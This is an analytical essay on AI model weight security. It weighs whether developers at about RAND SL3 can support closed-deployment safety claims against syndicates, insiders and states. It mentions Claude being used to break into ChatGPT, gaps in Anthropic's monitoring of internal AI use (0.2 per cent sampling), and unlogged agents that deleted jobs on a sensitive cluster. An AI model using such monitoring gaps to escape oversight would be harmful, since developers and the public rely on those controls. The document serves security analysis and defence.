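OpenAI has already tightened security because of a model's cyber ability. When it paused some work on Astra in August, it also announced stronger weight protection and encryption, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was worried about both malicious users and what the model might do without authorisation, so we can't infer from this case how much extra security it thought the risk of theft alone required.

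A developer could avoid much of the ambiguity by naming the attackers its security must stop and assuming they have the best available AI models. The table compares this approach with using a fixed security-level label.

| | "Our weights are at SL3" | "A criminal syndicate with the best available models would probably fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | SL3 measures, or evidence that the system meets RAND's goal | A realistic attack by people with a syndicate's resources and current models |
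| After a much better hacking model appears | The label stays the same, even if syndicates can now get in | The developer has to test the claim again |
| After defences improve | The listed measures stay the same, even if some are no longer necessary | The developer may be able to drop a costly measure |
| Main weakness | It can go out of date without anyone noticing | Tests are expensive, and people can disagree about which models are available |

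"Best available" should mean available to the attacker. For a syndicate, that includes open models and whatever it can get from public services by evading their safeguards. A state may also have its own models or stolen ones. Testers could use the strongest model they can get, with its safeguards off. This would overstate what most syndicates can do today but leave a margin for leaked models and better open ones.

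RAND's fixed list of security measures would still be useful, because engineers told only to stop a syndicate would not know which locks, logs and approvals to install. A developer could build from the list and date its security claim, for example by stating that in December 2026 ten professionals with a named set of models spent three months trying to reach the weights and failed. If a much stronger model came out in February, the developer would have to repeat the test before relying on the claim again.

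## Which closed-deployment arguments hold at the security developers have reached

A developer that wants to date its security claim must know which security level it meets on that date. The best public evidence of developers' levels is second-hand. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

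*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Brianna Rosen's view that OpenAI and Anthropic "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she said was well below what they would need against a state like China. Rosen used to work for the White House National Security Council and has researched security at both companies. The article also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, who said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

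Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see most access controls or check where a company keeps copies of its weights. This makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because RAND could have missed gaps as well as strengths.

It also matters how far below SL3 the companies are. Faisal places them "at or just below" SL3, while Mehta says "at or below", which could include SL2. Rosen's remark suggests that they have most of SL3 in place with some gaps, but even one gap can make theft much more likely. Suppose a syndicate tries five independent routes to the weights, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. Its overall chance is about 10 per cent. If a gap raises the chance on one route to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 54 per cent.

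### What Anthropic's August report leaves out of scope

Anthropic and the reviewers disagree less about state attackers. The company published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary from a security blog, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. According to this summary, Anthropic confirms that the scope of its ASL-3 protections still excludes both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day flaws. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently protects its weights against these attackers.

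Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its statement about them is an informed guess. The reported rating of OpenAI supports that guess. Google publishes the security levels it recommends and says its actual security may often exceed them, which gives outsiders little evidence of the level it has reached. OpenAI doesn't name attackers in its published frameworks, but it has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The hiring suggests OpenAI takes state attackers seriously and is a step towards stronger security, but it isn't evidence that the company has reached a particular security level.

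Anthropic lists ten notable controls. They include the two-person approval and limits on outgoing data that it introduced in 2025, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, restrictions on where in the cloud the weights can be stored, and rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. Several of these match RAND's SL3 list. However, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It has a good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions prevent the public from using the list to determine whether the company is at SL3 or below it.

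One in-scope group, corporate espionage teams, may already be too strong for these controls. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that this group includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, so a hostile team there would probably start much closer to the weights than a syndicate would.

Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing from providers whose security varies, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. Its third reason is that theft becomes more attractive as developers close the easier ways to get a model's abilities. Suppose a state would pay $500 million for a model and can get 70 per cent of that value by distillation. Stealing the weights is then worth an extra $150 million. If better defences reduce the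 share it can get by distillation to 20 per cent, theft is worth an extra $400 million. A developer that makes distillation harder may therefore need stronger weight security.

### How a developer can show that it holds a level

Auditors can check that security measures exist, for example by sampling access logs to see whether a second person approved each request. Penetration testers look for flaws in an agreed set of systems, usually over days or weeks. A red team has a goal, such as copying the weights, and can try any permitted route to it, including deceiving staff. Its results bear most directly on a security level's goal, which is to stop an attacker of a given strength.

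A successful attack disproves a security claim, but a failed one supports it only slightly. If an attacker had a 26 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Ruling out even a 5 per cent chance of success with 95 per cent confidence takes about 60 failures. At RAND's upper budget for an OC3 operation, 60 realistic attempts would cost $60 million. For OC4, they would cost $600 million and take 6,000 person-years.

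No developer will do that, so developers have to combine cheaper kinds of evidence. For instance, a red team can start with an employee laptop that has already been hacked, skipping the months a real attacker might spend getting one. This tests the inner defences, but not how hard it is to hack a laptop in the first place.

Outside testing finds problems that developers miss. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that a bug-hunting effort used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September. Breaking into a public service is not the same as reaching the weights, but the case is a reason not to rely on a company's own view of its defences. Similarly, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

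A developer that calls its security "aligned with" SL3 provides much weaker evidence. The phrase may mean only that its engineers consulted RAND's list of measures. Readers can't tell from it which measures the developer skipped, how much of the company the others cover, or whether anyone has tried to break through them.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use has gaps in coverage. The company checks all the output it gets from common coding agents when they use extended reasoning, but ai.rud.is reports that it samples only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. At that rate, if someone made 100 requests, the chance that the monitor examined at least one would be about 18 per cent. In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log started agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company discovered them only because one deleted many jobs. An assessment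 that recorded only whether Anthropic monitors its internal AI use would miss both gaps.

Independent reviewers who see the redacted details could help. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in some circumstances, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it had not. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Access to models doesn't by itself let evaluators test how the company stores its weights. If Anthropic thinks RAND underrated its security, it could give a security team the access needed to test weight storage and publish the security level the team finds.

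### Four claims at about SL3

The available evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI can probably stop most criminal syndicates, though possible gaps leave some doubt, and that neither can claim to stop a state that targets it. Anthropic, at least, also cannot claim to stop engineers who have access to the weights. The table applies these findings to four claims a developer might make. The "uplift view" is that the weights need to be secured only against people the model would make dangerous, the "state view" is that they need to be secured against the most capable states, and the "shared view" is that the level of security needed depends partly on other developers.

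| The developer claims its model will not lead to | Who could use a stolen copy | Who could steal it at about SL3 | Uplift view | State view | Shared view | Is about SL3 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons made by beginners | Beginners; groups without biologists | States; some insiders | SL2+ (Google), but SL3 is easier to defend | SL3, or SL4 if states let copies spread | SL3, or less if open models give the same help | Probably, if the developer closes its gaps and copies rarely spread |
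| New weapons made by expert teams | Well-funded teams; state programmes that lack a top specialist | States; some insiders | SL4 | SL4, or SL5 if a top-tier state would gain | SL4 for the industry, though one company may promise less | No |
| Severe cyberattacks | Criminals; states | States; some insiders; perhaps syndicates with better AI | SL2+ if society can absorb a theft, otherwise SL4 | SL4, or SL5 for a top-priority target | Depends on what open models can do | Perhaps for attacks by criminals; no for attacks by states |
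| Dangerous progress through automated AI research | States with data centres and AI engineers; large AI companies | States; some insiders | SL4 or SL5 | SL5, though Anthropic and Google recommend about SL4 | SL4 or more, unless a credible regime binds the states concerned | No |

The views differ most on known weapons and cyberattacks. For new weapons and automated research, even the uplift view requires stronger security than developers have reached, because the states that can steal the model are also the ones that could use it.

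### Known weapons made by beginners

The difference between SL3 and "just below" SL3 matters most for this claim, because SL3 is meant to stop the syndicates and terrorist groups that could steal the weights and would then need the model's help. If these groups can exploit a gap in security, the argument fails even without a state attacker.

If the gaps are closed, most of the remaining risk may still come from states that steal the weights and then lose them or pass them on. In an example with invented numbers, syndicates have a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a year, insiders 1 per cent and states 30 per cent. A copy held by a syndicate or insider has a 50 per cent chance of spreading, and a state's copy 10 per cent. Half the copies that spread are useful to beginners. The total chance that a theft leads to the spread of a copy useful to beginners is then about 2.25 per cent,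 and states account for two-thirds of it. If SL4 cut the states' chance of theft to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 1 per cent.

Whether 2.25 per cent is acceptable depends on what a beginner could do with the copy. Anthropic expects dangerous help to come mostly from long, repeated interactions. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single conversation could help substantially. If that is right, a thief who sells brief access to a stolen model and a jailbreak that works only once are both more dangerous than Anthropic's reasoning suggests. The argument therefore also strengthens the case for better safeguards on the service.

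Thezvi also questions the assumption that well-resourced groups gain little from a model because they could already make known weapons. A model that makes the work much easier could lead more of them to try. A state that could make a weapon in five years but wouldn't bother might do it if the model cut the time to one year. The developer can leave such a state out of its argument only if it makes the narrower claim that the model will not enable attacks that were previously impossible.

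A developer at SL3 can therefore make a reasonable argument about beginners, provided it tests its defences against syndicates and deals separately with insiders and people who use unguarded models inside the company.

### New weapons made by expert teams

SL3 is not enough once a model can replace a scarce specialist, because a state programme that lacks the specialist may be able to steal the model. Anthropic says its current models can't replace such a specialist, though they may significantly help teams that lack one. Its present argument about new weapons therefore depends more on the models' limited capabilities than on the security of their weights.

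A developer could instead argue that theft would add only a tolerable amount of risk. Anthropic's August report gives some of the estimates this argument would need. As thezvi describes them, each well-resourced actor has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting to create such a weapon, and each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. A successful weapon has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being used, deliberately or by accident, within a decade.

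Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Thezvi also gives overall figures of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

Suppose a stolen model doubles one actor's chance of success. This adds between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 to the risk over a decade. Anthropic says that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the event itself could cost tens of trillions. If it costs $20 trillion, the theft adds between $100 million and $40 billion of expected damage. The higher figure would justify very expensive security, but the lower one might not.

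Thezvi thinks several of Anthropic's estimates are too low, especially the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed and the chance of an accidental release. He also points out that multiplying several supposedly unlikely steps can produce misleadingly small numbers. These are good reasons not to rely on the low end of Anthropic's range. The range is also wide enough that a developer could use it to support either SL3 or SL4, so it is a weak basis for accepting a theft.

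### Severe cyberattacks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although they are the biggest driver of change in the August report, according to ai.rud.is. The policy therefore gives little help to a developer that wants to make a claim about cyberattacks and has to choose which attackers to consider.

SL3 may support the claim that criminals will not get an unguarded copy. This claim is weaker than the equivalent claim for biological weapons because better hacking models help the same criminals break in. The argument is harder to make for states. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of attacks, and a state that already has excellent hackers can still gain on all three.

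States also seem to be building such tools already. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes an AI tool called Artex that can automate attacks on many organisations. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using advanced AI tools to break into systems at several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If the officials are right, AI companies at SL3 face attackers who have breached organisations with far more experience of foreign spies. But a state that already has a good hacking tool gains less from stealing another.

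A top-tier state could still want a model that makes discoveries its own tools cannot. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Few things would interest a signals intelligence agency more than a way to read encrypted messages, so an AI company with such findings could well become one of the state's highest priorities and face an OC5 operation. The thief might not need the weights, because a written account of the discovery is small enough to pass easily through a limit on outgoing data.

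Under the shared view, this claim depends on which models people can download. According to a commentary on ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, an openly available model, is about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that were true of hacking, a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would add little to what attackers could already do, but the commentary offers the comparison only as an opinion. To use this argument, a developer would need to run the same cyber tests on both models, with the closed model's safeguards off.

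At SL3, developers can still use Google's argument that society can adapt to a theft. The argument is somewhat stronger than at SL2+ because fewer criminals get the weights.

### Automated AI research after 10 November

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). On 10 November 2026, it said in its amended S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this finding on the progress it expected, not on what its current models had done.

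Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July and appears to have been in force in November. It allows Anthropic to treat the threshold as met based on expectations alone. This is sensible for security, because stronger defences take much longer to build than a model takes to become dangerous. Because of this rule, the finding does not prove that a thief could automate AI research with anything Anthropic holds today.

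The models Anthropic holds today are still valuable. Model 2, the unreleased model described in the August report, scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses both models heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. Thezvi thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2. A foreign AI company could use the model to speed up its engineering even if it still needed its own researchers.

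Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold have roughly SL4 security, and its stated aim of stopping teams backed by top-tier states probably requires SL5. Its current security is about SL3 and explicitly excludes the relevant state attackers from the threats it covers. By its own standard, Anthropic does not have a closed-deployment argument for the models it expects to build. The argument for its current models is uncertain because it depends on how much a state could use them to speed up its own research.

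Anthropic does not breach its policy by failing that standard, because the policy only recommends roughly SL4 to the industry. The company's plans for itself set no security level, but its risk reports must discuss how its protections compare with the recommendation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says these reports will appear every three to six months, so the next should be out by mid-February 2027.

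The policy's firmer commitments probably don't force a delay either. Anthropic must match its competitors' protection if every competitor with a similarly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. If OpenAI has such a model or will soon, it would struggle to make that argument given its reported security. Anthropic must also delay if it can't make the argument itself and there is clear evidence that it is well ahead. Such evidence is hard to find while OpenAI has comparable public models and keeps others private.

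Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. The delay is meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", as quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, though he still opposes a general pause.

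Johnson describes the delay as one of public release and employee use. Amodei does mention decisions to hold back some releases until the classifiers improve and to limit internal use of one model, but these are separate from the pretraining delay. Delaying pretraining helps with theft in a way the other decisions don't, because there are no weights to steal before the company trains the model, and a trained model is a target even if the company keeps it private.

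### What a developer can still argue

A developer whose security is too weak to support the full argument can make a narrower claim. Anthropic could say that criminals and beginners will probably not get its research models, but that a determined state might. This would be honest and would tell regulators what the safeguards achieve. Most of the original argument still holds for known weapons, because beginners are the main concern there. Little of it holds for automated research, because the actors the narrower claim leaves out are the ones with the data centres.

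Raising security would restore the wider claim, but probably not soon. Mehta reports that Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access, with classified threat assessments and expertise from the government. Anthropic has begun work on isolated environments, and could protect its most valuable weights first by moving its best research models into them before its public ones. The public models would also need isolation if they were nearly as good at research.

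Six weeks is enough to close some known gaps, but not to redesign data centres or check hardware down to its source code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at current security the developer's new model has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen each month, and that the developer will reach SL4 in 18 months. If it trained the model at once, the chance of a theft before then would be about 30 per cent, ignoring the time training takes. Delaying six weeks without improving security would reduce this only to 28 per cent. If the developer used the six weeks to halve the monthly chance, the figure would fall to about 15 per cent. A short delay therefore reduces the risk much more if the developer uses it to improve security.

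Amodei says Anthropic could extend the delay if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. The commitment would be stronger if the company named the attackers it must be able to stop before training begins. Otherwise, when training begins, outsiders can't tell whether security has improved enough or the company has decided it can't wait any longer.

A developer can limit its models for longer by making training conditional on reaching the required security level. Of these options, only this one can preserve the full claim about automated research while security remains near SL3. It is also very expensive for a company whose competitors continue training. Amodei wants legislation to address this by blocking companies from training or deploying models beyond certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic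 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the law covered every company with a comparable model and specified which attackers their security must withstand, companies could also no longer excuse weak security by pointing out that a rival's is no better. The law would not bind developers in other countries.

Finally, a developer can argue that the model would not be dangerous even if stolen. Trained refusals don't support this argument because a thief can remove them, so the model must lack the dangerous ability. For biological weapons, a developer might filter the training data, then test whether someone with the weights can restore the missing knowledge. Detailed virology is of little use in a research model, so filtering it out should reduce the model's usefulness less than it would for a general product.

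This does not work for automated research, because the dangerous ability is the one the developer is trying to create. Even a research model with no knowledge of biology could help a state build a successor with that knowledge. Developers can still argue for a while that their models are not yet good enough to make theft catastrophic, but they need tests that can detect when this stops being true. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic would need harder tests, or direct measurements of how much its models speed up research, to make this argument for the model it plans to start training in January.
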